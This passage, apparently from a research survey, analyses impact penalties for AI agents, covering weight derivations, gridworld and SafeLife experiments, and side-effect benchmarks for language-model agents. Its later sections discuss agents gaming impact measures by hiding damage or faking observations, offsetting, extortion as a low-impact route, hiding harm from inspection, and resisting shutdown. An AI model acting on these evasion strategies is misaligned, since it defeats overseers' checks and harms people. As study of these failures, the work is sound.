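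The stand-in reward favours dismantling, which earns an average of 0.6 points per step against 0.4 for leaving the machine alone. The robot's later prospects favour waiting. With the machine in pieces, the robot can satisfy only an owner who wants parts, so V̄ = 0.6 × 100 = 60. With the machine whole it can satisfy either owner, and V̄ = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 99 = 99.4. (The 99 is there because dismantling the machine at that point takes a step.)

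If the baseline is a whole machine, dismantling scores 0.6 − 39.4λ per step and waiting scores 0.4. The robot waits if λ is above 0.2/39.4 = 1/197, which corresponds to an average wait of less than 198 steps.

| Average wait for the true goal | λ | Score with machine in pieces | Score with machine whole | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.111 | −3.78 | 0.4 | Wait |
| 100 steps | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.4 | Wait |
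| 500 steps | 0.002 | 0.52 | 0.4 | Dismantle |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the advantage of a whole machine shrinks from 39.4 to 3.4, and the robot waits only if the owner will decide within 18 steps on average.

If the designer doubles the rewards of both possible goals, the 0.2 and the 39.4 also double, and the robot behaves as before with the same λ. This is an improvement on a fixed penalty. But the designer has to put the possible goals on a common scale, because doubling only the reward for parts lowers the 198 steps to about 50.

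The example also corrects Turner's original remark. If the designer becomes 95% sure that the owner wants parts, the stated goal is much less likely to be wrong, and the robot waits only if the average delay is below about 5.5 steps. The formula for λ stays the same, because in this derivation λ depends on how soon the agent will learn the true goal. Doubts about the stated reward enter through the distribution.

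### What the derivation assumes

The agent can see the whole state of the world, but it learns nothing about the true goal until the human reveals all of it in a single step. From then on it pursues that goal perfectly. The agent's actions don't affect when the human reveals the goal, so the agent can't delay or prevent the correction.

Under this last assumption, the agent's score rises whenever V̄ rises, so the agent gains by acquiring power, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises such gains, partly to protect the off-switch. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing a world with people might stop them from correcting it, or might go so far away that they can't easily reach it.

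The baseline in this formula doesn't affect the agent's choices, because V̄(s′) is the same whatever the agent does. Removing it leaves a plain bonus for keeping options open. An agent with this objective would therefore have the same reason to take the sushi as an agent with the future-task reward and no reference agent. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task setting as approximately a special case of their theorem. They don't claim to have derived any existing impact measure, and say that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains is still "more of an art than a science".

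### Testing attainable utility against the new criterion

Turner and colleagues used the delayed-goal score to grade an agent with attainable utility preservation in the Options and Damage worlds. The agent follows its penalised task reward for ten steps. Its grade is the reward it has collected under a "true" goal it was never given, plus the most it could still earn under that goal from the state it has reached. They compared this grade with that of an agent that maximises only the task reward.

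In Options, the penalised agent did better on 780 of 1,000 randomly generated true goals, with a median advantage of about 10 points. In Damage, it did better on only 493, with a median difference of about zero. The researchers don't know why the results differ between the two worlds. The true goals came from the same random process as the agent's auxiliary goals, so the test should have suited the agent.

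The other two true goals were less like the auxiliary ones. The first gave 1 point for being at the goal square and subtracted 2 for the side effect. With this goal, the penalised agent was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. The second reversed the sign of every reward, which made the side effect desirable. The penalised agent was then behind by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, because it could still cause the side effect once it learned that the side effect was desirable.

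These results support keeping options open, but they don't test p/(1 − p). The researchers set λ to 0.01 by hand and multiplied the task reward by 0.004, which is equivalent to a λ of 2.5 with the original reward. For a random wait averaging ten steps, the formula would give 0.11. They also tried a penalty without the absolute value, which penalises the agent for gains in average ability and rewards it for losses, the opposite of the derived formula. It led to the same behaviour, so the results from these two worlds can't show which form is right.

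### Choosing the distribution over goals

The designer has to estimate p and describe a distribution over possible true goals instead of picking λ directly. Turner and colleagues say this distribution is itself hard to specify.

The designer can't avoid the choice by assuming complete ignorance about the true reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same range, every state has the same average reward, so R̄ can't guide the agent. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent then only tries to keep its options open and has no reason to do the task. The designer needs a distribution whose average is the stated reward, for example the stated reward plus random errors. The designer still has to choose the size of those errors, which represents how wrong the stated reward may be.

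This also limits the derivation to goals whose stated reward is a fair average of what people might really want. If an agent has some other goal, such as flooding a city, someone can still subtract the penalty with λ = p/(1 − p), but the theorem gives no reason to think that this is the right weight.

The future-task approach keeps the current reward separate, so the agent can still pursue its task when the distribution over future goals is uniform. A uniform distribution makes the penalty value-agnostic. But half of the possible next tasks might require a broken vase, so the agent spares the vase only because a whole one can still be broken later. For the same reason, it would count permanently removing asbestos from a building as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from human feedback. A learned distribution could favour buildings without asbestos, but the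 penalty would then fail in the same cases as the value learning it was meant to back up.

### When the true goal is missing from the distribution

Suppose the workshop's owner cares most about some photographs on a shelf, and neither of the robot's two possible goals involves them. The robot can ruin the photographs without changing V̄, so no value of p protects them.

Attainable utility preservation depends on goals overlapping. The large advantages in the 2022 experiment suggest that they do, though it tested only two tiny worlds. Overlap is likely when harm to the unlisted goal also destroys something that many listed goals need, which isn't the case with the photographs.

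A bigger set of goals makes a gap less likely but doesn't rule it out. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, all drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but they come from a given set and don't depend on what the assistant does.

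*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a deeper objection to assistance games, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Delayed specification assumes they do, since the person must have a complete reward function to reveal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a designer does better by continually updating the reward, through feedback, questions and what the agent learns from its surroundings, than by fixing it at the start. This supports the motive behind delayed specification but conflicts with its assumption that the goal is revealed all at once. If the agent learns the goal piece by piece, a single probability p no longer describes the wait, and λ has to be derived again.

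### Other ways to avoid choosing λ

A weight can also follow from the range of the rewards, without any model of the true goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adds up five scores in order of priority, with low impact fourth and the task last. The impact score extends attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world and has to average over the states it might be in. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, the condition on the last two weights is

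α₄ > (2B/|c|) · α₅

where α₄ is the weight on low impact, α₅ is the weight on the task, and c is a constant between −1 and 0. With B = 10 and c = −0.1, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. Any difference of 0.1 or more in the impact score then outweighs the largest possible difference in task reward. This is close to Balogh's condition for replacing a veto with a fixed penalty, and it has the drawback of a strict priority. Nayebi leaves the auxiliary goals open, requiring only that they be diverse.

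Balogh objects that both the future-task approach and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, when what matters is the futures of other people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options directly. For each person and each possible goal g, they take the discounted probability C(g) that the person will attain the goal, given a model of how people with that goal behave. The person's power is

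log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

summed over the possible goals. Seven axioms lead to this form and require ζ to be above 1, and the paper suggests 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits. Because C always lies between 0 and 1, the problem of putting goals on a common scale doesn't arise. The robot tries to increase a total over all people and future times that gives extra weight to those with the least power.

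Much of this objective follows from stated principles, though Heitzig and Potham chose the exact formula for C because it was the simplest that fitted their axioms. They must also supply a set of possible human goals, which they hope to extract from large language models, and several constants that express attitudes to risk and inequality. They call the approach "completely goal-agnostic" because the robot never forms a belief about what anyone wants. The objective has no λ because it has no task reward. They hypothesize that a robot which only empowers people will be useful as well as safe, and they leave the empirical tests to a companion paper.

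## Does one penalty work across different tasks in practice?

If a penalty works for any goal, a designer should be able to choose it once, ideally with one weight, and use it for many tasks. The gridworld experiments hardly test this. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used a weight of λ = 0.67 in all five of their worlds, but success was always worth 1 point and each world had only one thing that could go wrong. A better test needs several tasks in one environment that has many things the agent could damage.

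*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced such an environment. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate and others grow unpredictably, so one careless move can set off changes that keep spreading after the agent has left.

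The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. There are three kinds of task:

- In building tasks, the agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to the blue squares.
- In removal tasks, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes.
- In navigation tasks, it earns a single point for reaching the exit.

The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward and which a safe agent should leave alone. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

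To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let each level run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes. They then compare the typical locations of each kind of cell with those in a run where the agent never acted. They use this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it might just learn to pass the test. In training, they use a cruder penalty that takes λ points from the agent when a cell changes from its starting value and gives them back when the cell returns to it. Changes to the agent's own cell and the task cells don't count.

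### The same weight in five kinds of level

Wainwright and Eckersley tested each trained agent on 100 levels of each kind, ten times per level. In the table, the first figure is the share of the task the agent completed. The second is the damage to green patterns, as a percentage of the most damage the agent could have done.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, static level | 48% / 35% | 48% / 33% | 42% / 21% | 26% / 13% |
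| Removal, static level | 76% / 27% | 70% / 21% | 70% / 19% | 49% / 12% |
| Building, with spawners | 48% / 27% | 39% / 22% | 29% / 23% | 3% / 7% |
| Removal, with spawners | 76% / 28% | 70% / 23% | 29% / 10% | 1% / 1% |

Performance almost always fell as the penalty weight rose, and no single weight was clearly best. For the two static tasks, Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise, although agents with that weight still did more than half as much damage as those with no penalty.

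At λ = 1, the agent kept 88% of its unpenalised performance in static building and 92% in static removal, but only 60% and 38% in levels with spawners. So the surroundings mattered more than the goal. Building and removal earn different amounts per cell, yet in static levels the penalty reduced performance on both by about a tenth. Adding spawners made the same weight much stricter for the same goal. (The figures for the static levels come from one trained agent per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.)

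The fifth kind of level is navigation, where an agent with no penalty reached the exit 64% of the time. With a penalty weight of only 0.1, the agent reached the exit 6.7% of the time and did no less damage to the green patterns. At that weight, the penalty for ten changed cells cancels the 1 point for reaching the exit, and these levels are full of patterns that change by themselves. The agent also had no memory and easily got stuck in loops, so a better agent might do better under the same penalty.

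### Why the penalty made agents destroy yellow patterns

In removal levels with spawners, the unpenalised agent had a side-effect score of 9% for yellow patterns, about what random variation produces if the agent never touches them. With the penalty at λ = 0.5, the score was 91%.

The cause is the starting-state baseline. Suppose a spawner produces five yellow cells after the level begins. At λ = 0.5, the agent loses 2.5 points as they appear. If it destroys them, it gets those 2.5 points back, which is more than it would earn for removing two red cells. Destroying the spawner also prevents later losses. The same incentive to interfere led earlier agents to take the sushi off the belt.

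The penalty also discouraged agents from finishing. In training, reaching the exit starts a new level, where new yellow cells soon cause more losses. At λ = 0.5, the agent still completed 70% of the removal task but took an average of 988 of the 1,000 allowed steps, instead of 131.

Changing the weight λ wouldn't have fixed this, because λ only changes the size of the incentive, and the incentive encourages the wrong behavior. At λ = 1.5, the score for yellow patterns fell to 11%, but the agent completed only 1% of its task.

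### Attainable utility in the same game

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Three were building tasks: an easy one, one with more green cells, and one with spawners. The fourth was an easy removal task.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the earlier method of giving each state its own random reward. Instead, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, on what the agent saw. The autoencoder compressed each view of the game into a single number that nobody had chosen to represent green patterns, and this number became the only auxiliary reward.

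Another network then spent a million steps learning Q₁(s, a), the amount of auxiliary reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on

R(s, a) − λ · |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)|

while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. If the weight is too high too early, the agent learns to stand still before it can find a careful way to do its task. The designer therefore has to choose how fast the penalty grows as well as its final weight.

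The next table compares these agents with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a penalty based on distance from the starting state, much like the one Wainwright and Eckersley used.

| Task | Reward with attainable utility | Side effects with attainable utility | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | Slightly higher | 28% as many | Few side effects, less reward |
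| Removal, easy | About the same | About 75% as many | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many | Fewer side effects still, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% as many | Usually no reward at all |

In static levels, the starting-state penalty was often better at protecting green patterns, because the agent causes almost every change there. It failed in levels with spawners, where attainable utility had one of its best results.

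The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task with the same settings, the penalised agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% in the other runs. The results depended a lot on which levels the game generated. Turner and colleagues tested most agents on the same levels used to train them. When each episode used a new level, the penalty still reduced side effects, but agents with and without it generally did more damage as the number of levels grew.

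The extra reward in two of the tasks is surprising, since a penalty can't improve on a policy that already earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn faster. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, later summarised these experiments as scaling up "without sacrificing performance on the intended task", although reward was lower on the building task with more green cells.

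Turner has since added a note to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a web post about the paper, rejecting the idea that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now thinks of reward as something that changes the agent during training, a bit like a learning rate for each piece of data. On that view, λ affects which habits the agent learns, and the trained agent need not weigh impact against reward. This doesn't change the measured behaviour, but we have less reason to assume that an agent would make the same trade-off in a new situation.

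### Did the weight carry over?

Turner and colleagues tuned the penalty weight λ and the other settings only on the easy building task, then used them for all four tasks. At λ = 0.1, the agents stayed useful and did less damage on every task, which is direct evidence that a weight can transfer between tasks.

The range of tasks is narrow, though. Three of the four reward building, so the weight had to transfer to only one new goal, removing cells. On that goal, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In SafeLife 1.0, removing a cell earns a third as much reward as building one, which should make a given weight stricter for removal. The weaker result suggests that something else mattered more, perhaps how well the learned auxiliary reward reflected damage to green patterns in those levels.

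The researchers varied the penalty weight λ only on the easy building task. The agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. Nobody knows whether the safe range is similar for the removal task, or whether 0.1 is near the bottom of that range.

The penalty's weight and formula transferred across tasks, but Turner and colleagues learned a new auxiliary reward and a new Q₁ for each task's levels. The only experience they shared between tasks was from the easy building task, which they also used for the task with spawners. A designer with a new task would have to repeat the 1.1 million steps of preparation.

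Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested whether a trained penalty could be reused. They trained a "safe agent" whose only reward came from SafeLife's own record of side effects. They then trained a second agent on a task, penalising it by how far its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on the static removal task could, without further training, influence an agent building in changing levels.

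Reusing a safe agent worked about as well as training a new one for each task, though the new agents did somewhat better in the changing building levels. Miret and colleagues used a weight of 0.005 for all the reused safe agents and 0.01 for all the new ones. For comparison, they used an ordinary SafeLife penalty with a weight of 0.3 on all four tasks. It was competitive on three, but in removal with changing patterns the agent did little damage and never learned the task. They chose the weights by judging which gave the best overall results, so the experiment shows that one weight could suit four tasks but doesn't show that someone could have picked it beforehand.

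The reused part was also a policy rather than a measure of impact. The safe agent had learned SafeLife's rules and what the game counts as damage. Outside the game, someone would have to provide a similar signal for damage.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Developers already use a penalty of this kind for language models. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* notes that they often train a model by reinforcement learning while keeping it close to its pretrained version. This limits how much the model's behaviour changes, not how much the model changes the world. A model could therefore be penalised heavily for learning a harmless new writing style, but not at all for deleting a database with a command its pretrained version would also have used.

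Most recent work on side effects in language-model agents has focused on testing for them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* shows why developers need to measure side effects separately from success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the user's goal about equally often (in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The rate of unauthorised changes also depended on the surroundings, as in SafeLife. It was about 21–22% when the target was linked to other items or to records in another tool, and about 9–11% otherwise.

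The same benchmark has a simple version of the trade-off between impact and goal achievement. On 115 of the tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* instructed three models to confirm changes before making them. Unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the models reached the goal 13–17 percentage points less often. Much like an agent with Shah's flat penalty, an agent that always asked and never acted would make no unauthorised changes, so the researchers also recorded unnecessary questions. An instruction like this applies to any office task, but it has no weight that a designer could adjust.

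Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language models with a weighted penalty. The agent loses λ of reward each time it takes an action that a set of rules forbids, such as running a destructive command. They tested a small model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, where agents use real shell commands. The penalised agent broke the rules 0.66 times per episode, compared with 3.71 times for an agent rewarded only for success. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4, so it didn't avoid violations just by doing less. But both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so this test is weak evidence of how much the penalty reduces success. On easier administration and customer-service tasks, agents kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

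When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap". It can arise even with the success reward, because their training method compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the success reward is the same for all of them, and the agent learns only from the penalty. They therefore added a few examples of good behaviour and rewards for following the rules.

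Their method also puts the success reward and the penalty on a common scale before combining them. If it does so by dividing each by its spread across the attempts, as such methods often do, doubling every task reward would not change the training. This would remove one reason the penalty is stricter on some tasks than on others, but the penalty still covers only actions that someone has listed.

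### Does careful behaviour carry over to new tools?

A more general list could describe types of effect instead of particular commands. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only reads data, makes a change that the agent can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. A program replays the agent's actions and checks them against the labels, so nobody has to write a separate harm test for each task.

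Researchers trained small language models on office tasks and then tested them on an online shop with unfamiliar tools. One model's success rate in the shop rose from 74% to 83%, but its habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly. The models seemed to have learned to be careful with particular tool names. Showing them the labels helped only a little.

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained models to avoid specific bad actions, and found that this was no better than training on good examples alone. Li and Shi's results suggest that penalties can help, but their agents were penalized during their own attempts, whereas Kovalenko and Redchych's models learned from a fixed set of examples. A designer can't tell from either result what a penalty on general impact would do.

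Overman and Bayati's feedback-calibrated penalty is the closest descendant of attainable utility preservation for language models. Besides the text games, they tested it on a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, where weaker models scored a stronger agent's proposed changes. They used the same formula in both settings, but the weight depended on the feedback in each.

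### What makes general penalties hard to use outside games

The gridworld formulas compare each action with doing nothing, but real tasks may have no action that amounts to doing nothing. An assistant that ignores an urgent email, for example, still affects the sender. Even in SafeLife, cells next to the agent can't come to life or die, so an agent standing still beside a moving pattern disturbs it. Overman and Bayati let the designer name a cautious action for each situation, such as passing the decision to a person. The designer must then decide what counts as cautious, which in unfamiliar tasks may take as much thought as the task itself.

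Agents also can't see everything they affect. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that this limits existing impact measures to fairly simple environments, and notes that little research has addressed measuring impact when the agent sees only part of the world. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace. The benchmark can record that an email went out, but not what the recipient did next. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own, because an agent can observe its own actions even where it can't observe the state of the world. A designer could apply this limit to any goal, but a thousand harmless actions would count for more than one harmful one.

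Calculating the penalty is a third difficulty. Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, so a billion states means a billion billion pairs. Attainable utility avoids this by using a few auxiliary goals, but the agent must learn how well it could achieve each one, and if its estimates are poor, it is penalized for its own prediction errors. In SafeLife, the penalty worked with one auxiliary goal and did poorly with four or eight, the opposite of what Turner and colleagues expected from their gridworlds. They also found that more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn.

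The preparation would also be dangerous outside a game, because an agent can't safely send emails at random for 100,000 steps to learn what it can do. Overman and Bayati avoid this problem by replacing the learned values with any scores that other models or simple rules can provide. This makes the penalty practical, but the penalty no longer measures what the agent could achieve, and its quality depends on what the scorers can detect.

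### Which meanings of "any goal" have researchers tested?

Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments provide some evidence for usefulness, the requirement that some penalty weight let the agent do something worthwhile for every reasonable goal. The experiments cover building and removal tasks but leave navigation for later work. Wainwright and Eckersley found that the starting-state penalty did badly on navigation even at 0.1, the lowest weight they reported. A lower weight might have done better.

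No study set out to test whether the same penalty weight is equally strict across tasks. The 88% and 92% in static levels are mildly encouraging, but they compare only two goals with one crude penalty, and the figures for spawners show that the same weight can be much stricter elsewhere. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by training agents on one task with its rewards multiplied by different amounts, or on several tasks with the same range of rewards, and comparing how much each weight reduces performance.

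None of the SafeLife experiments tests safety under a harmful goal. The rewards don't depend on the green patterns, so an agent never earns points by destroying them, and the penalty only has to prevent careless damage. Overman and Bayati came closer on SWE-bench, where weaker models restrained a stronger agent that had been deliberately misaligned. However, their penalty weight rose whenever the agent did recorded harm, so the experiment doesn't show that a penalty fixed in advance could restrain an agent with a goal the penalty's designer hadn't foreseen.

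## Which goals does such a penalty serve badly?

In SafeLife, an agent can build or remove cells without touching any green patterns, so its goal rarely conflicts with low impact. Many of the goals people might give an AI would conflict with low impact more often.

### Goals that need large effects

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Turner what "low impact" could mean for an AI meant to help people through a period of rapid change. Christiano wanted AI systems to help design and enforce agreements on dangerous technologies, negotiate, improve institutions and build better-aligned AI. AI systems that did this well would change the world a great deal.

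Christiano also doubted that a catastrophe would stand out as the high-impact option. In the bad outcome he considered the default, AI makes the world change ever faster, people understand less of what is happening, and they come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer choose where they are heading. He asked in what sense this involves more objective impact than the help people wanted.

Suppose a plan to broker a treaty scores 0.5 with an impact of 40, and a catastrophic plan scores 1 with an impact of 50. The treaty gives less score per unit of impact than the catastrophe, so no weight makes the agent choose it. A hard limit of 45 would still allow the treaty and rule out the catastrophe, provided the impact measure is accurate to within a few units. But if the treaty changes the world more than a slow catastrophe does, any limit that allows the treaty also allows the catastrophe.

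Turner replied that low-impact agents could help by slowing things down, since each could change the world only by a small, bounded amount and none would surprise people with a sudden gain in ability. He thought a good measure should also stop a group of agents from having more impact than the sum of their budgets. Armstrong's example of two AIs with the same task shows that this is hard to guarantee. Even the sum of a million small budgets could be large, which matters because Christiano's scenario doesn't require any single agent to do much.

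Turner also hoped that low-impact AIs could give researchers technical advice on solving the rest of the alignment problem. He admitted that using this advice would not itself be low-impact without some further idea. A designer could exempt the advice's effects from the penalty, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with their message, but then the penalty would not protect against bad advice.

A more capable agent can sometimes do more within the same budget. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner expects that giving an agent a solar system's worth of computing hardware would leave its impact budget roughly unchanged but perhaps let it make several times as many paperclips, because it could use the budget more efficiently. Efficiency helps less when the goal is a treaty, because a treaty is meant to change what people do.

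Christiano did see a use for low impact if people could one day build an AI that would quickly transform the world, decided not to, and mainly worried about doing so by accident. He thought this was a coherent situation to plan for, but an unlikely one.

### Goals with a disruptive middle

Replacing a roof changes little once the job is finished, but halfway through, the house is open to the rain. Turner listed, as one requirement, that an impact measure should penalise any plan that would have a high impact if someone switched the agent off partway. He didn't want juggling bombs to count as low-impact just because the juggler is good. His own measure meets this requirement because, after each action, it is calculated as if the agent will do nothing more.

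Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such an agent can consider jumping but can't plan its landing. They suggest forecasting an action's effects differently, for example by assuming that the agent continues its current policy. This would let the roofer start work but would also remove the protection against an interruption.

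Turner listed low-impact plans that begin with high impact as an open problem, and said that the agent seems to need "some contortion" to carry them out. For example, in one of his early tests, the agent had to cross the path of a moving dog, and it waited until near the end of its plan to do so. If it had crossed earlier, the measure would have counted the effects of stepping in front of the dog and then standing still.

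### Goals with good or harmless side effects

Lindner and colleagues divide a complete reward function into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. They regard a penalty on change as a rough substitute for the second part. The substitute fails if it doesn't distinguish bad changes from neutral or good ones.

Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the plant's output, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste. To add some numbers, suppose one process makes 10 tonnes of product and 2 tonnes of poison, and another makes 10 tonnes of product and 6 tonnes of oxygen. With one point per tonne of product and a penalty of λ per tonne of waste, the poisonous process scores 10 − 2λ and the harmless one 10 − 6λ. The AI chooses the poisonous process at any positive λ below 5 and shuts the plant above that, so no positive λ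 makes it choose the harmless one.

The goal is partly at fault because it leaves out the poison. Turner expected that adding his penalty to a perfectly good goal would make an agent do smaller things that were still good. The plant fits this expectation. If the goal subtracted 50 points per tonne of poison, the AI would run the oxygen process at weights below about 1.7 and close the plant at higher ones, but never choose the poison. However, designers want a penalty mainly for goals that leave something out.

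Harmless effects can also overwhelm the measure, because in chaotic surroundings even walking across a room can change the weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. A high weight on the penalty then stops the agent from moving at all, and a weight low enough to let it move may also let it cause a hurricane.

The same objection applies, less strongly, to good side effects. If the plant's AI found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, people would want it to do so, but the penalty would discourage it. Lindner and colleagues concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. Missing one also leaves people no worse off than they were, whereas releasing poison harms them.

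They conclude that an impact measure needs some notion of which effects people value. With attainable utility preservation, the designer can supply this by choosing the auxiliary goals, since some goals depend on clean water and few depend on the exact amount of oxygen in the air. But choosing goals that cover enough situations is another specification problem, which the designer can get wrong in the same way as the original reward.

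This may be less of a burden than it sounds. Krakovna asked only that a measure be easier to design than a full account of human values, and in her AXRP interview she described the work on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". For the plant, a table of toxic substances would supply much of the information needed. Lindner and colleagues also mention a method, by Shah and others, that learns what people care about from the present state of the world. An intact vase in a busy corridor, for example, suggests that people have been careful to walk round it. An agent can learn little from that sort of evidence about a chemical nobody has made before.

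They also suggest using a high measured impact as a reason to ask the designer for feedback, instead of penalizing it. This would work for the treaty and the captured carbon, where a person could approve the plan. It wouldn't help with the poison, which has the lower measured impact of the two kinds of waste and so would be less likely to prompt a question.

### Goals an agent can reach through small but grave harms

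Wei Dai worried about an AI that deliberately causes extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme. Turner thought attainable utility preservation would make this unlikely because it limits how hard the agent tries to change the world in general and discourages anything that would make people switch the agent off. The agent couldn't rely on secrecy to avoid being switched off, since an extortionist has to make itself known to its victims.

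Wei Dai answered that causing suffering might take much less physical effort than the ordinary actions the AI would need for its task. For some goals, extortion might be the lowest-impact method. The AI could threaten people other than its operators and demand their silence. Or it could force its operators to leave it running until they would have switched it off anyway, which would leave the chance of shutdown unchanged.

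Turner said that a threat against the operators wouldn't be credible. His measure evaluates each action as if the agent then did nothing for the rest of the period, so in that forecast the operators see that nothing follows the threat and are free to respond. A threat that a separate machine carries out automatically might still be credible. Turner didn't want to make a universal claim about the other cases without more details, but noted that any power the agent gained by extortion would add to its penalty.

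They disagreed about how large the measured impact of extortion would be, and neither had a calculation to settle it. If trading and extortion raised the same amount of money and extortion had the lower measured impact, the agent would choose extortion at any positive penalty weight, just as the plant's AI chooses the poison.

The incentive to avoid disapproval also has a weakness that Turner described. He wrote that an agent would cause small, bad impacts only if it were practically sure that nobody would find out. This protects people against visible harm, but an agent could easily hide suffering inside a computer that nobody inspects.

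Turner wanted the measure to prevent catastrophes from which people can't recover, so he saw protection against temporary harms as a bonus. Wei Dai replied that people usually understand impact measures as a way to avoid negative side effects, and that a terrible event is one even if it is temporary. An agent could do something monstrous on a small scale and the measure would still succeed by Turner's standard.

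### Why any goal rewards getting round the penalty

Even an agent with an ordinary goal can have a reason to evade an impact penalty. If an action lowers measured impact by δ and task reward by c, the agent gains by taking it whenever λδ > c, where λ is the penalty's weight. This is true whether the action reduces the agent's real effect on the world or only its measured impact.

In the vase example, the shortcut saves 2 points but breaks the vase, which counts as one unit of impact. Suppose the agent can also give up 1 point to hide the breakage from the impact measure. Compared with the detour, breaking the vase openly is worth 2 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, and breaking it and hiding the breakage is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The agent therefore breaks the vase openly when λ is below 1, and breaks it and hides the breakage when λ is above 1. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the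 hidden breakage incurs no penalty.

Turner collected several such tricks. The agent could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it observations suited to that goal. Its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals would then stay the same while it pursued its real goal without limit. People's reactions to a plan also count towards its impact, so the agent could conceal the plan or keep people from reacting.

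Under Turner's measure, an agent can't reduce its penalty for rescuing a vase by putting it back on the belt, because later actions don't change the penalty for earlier ones. But the agent could offset the rescue in advance by building a machine that, at the press of a button, rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt.

Turner found it hard to say exactly what is wrong with this. Some people thought another example was a cancer cure that also kills patients when they would have died anyway. He suspected this example was confused, because you can't cleanly separate the effects of a single act. Penalising every movement of a machine separately would also be too restrictive, since it would stop an agent from building a self-driving car to take someone to work.

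### Intent verification

Turner proposed a remedy called intent verification, which relies on the offsetting part of the machine not helping to achieve the goal. An agent that wanted only to save the vase would lift it off the belt and leave it there. Turner therefore suggested checking whether each small action makes the agent's goal more attainable than doing nothing would. An action that fails the check gets a scaled penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out.

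The check is weaker for larger actions, such as "go to the store and buy food", because the agent could hide an offset inside one. For these, Turner suggested that the agent follow the same plan as an unpenalised agent, or a similar one, until the plan's impact becomes too large. He thought some version of this idea would quite likely remove the bad incentives altogether, though he acknowledged that even the simple check might be too strict.

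It seems too strict for Krakovna's example of the open front door. Closing the door on the way out doesn't help the agent do the shopping, so the agent would have to leave it open. Lindner and colleagues would instead use a diagram of causes and effects to decide what the agent may undo. The agent shouldn't undo anything that results from achieving its goal, such as the vase being intact, but it may undo things it did along the way, such as opening the door. This works for tasks with a definite end point, and they leave open what to do for other tasks.

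They also explain why they don't rely on Krakovna's own solution, which is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. An agent rewarded this way has a new reason to resist being switched off after it finishes. If the reward is large enough to prevent offsetting, it may also be large enough to make the agent ignore any harm the finished task causes.

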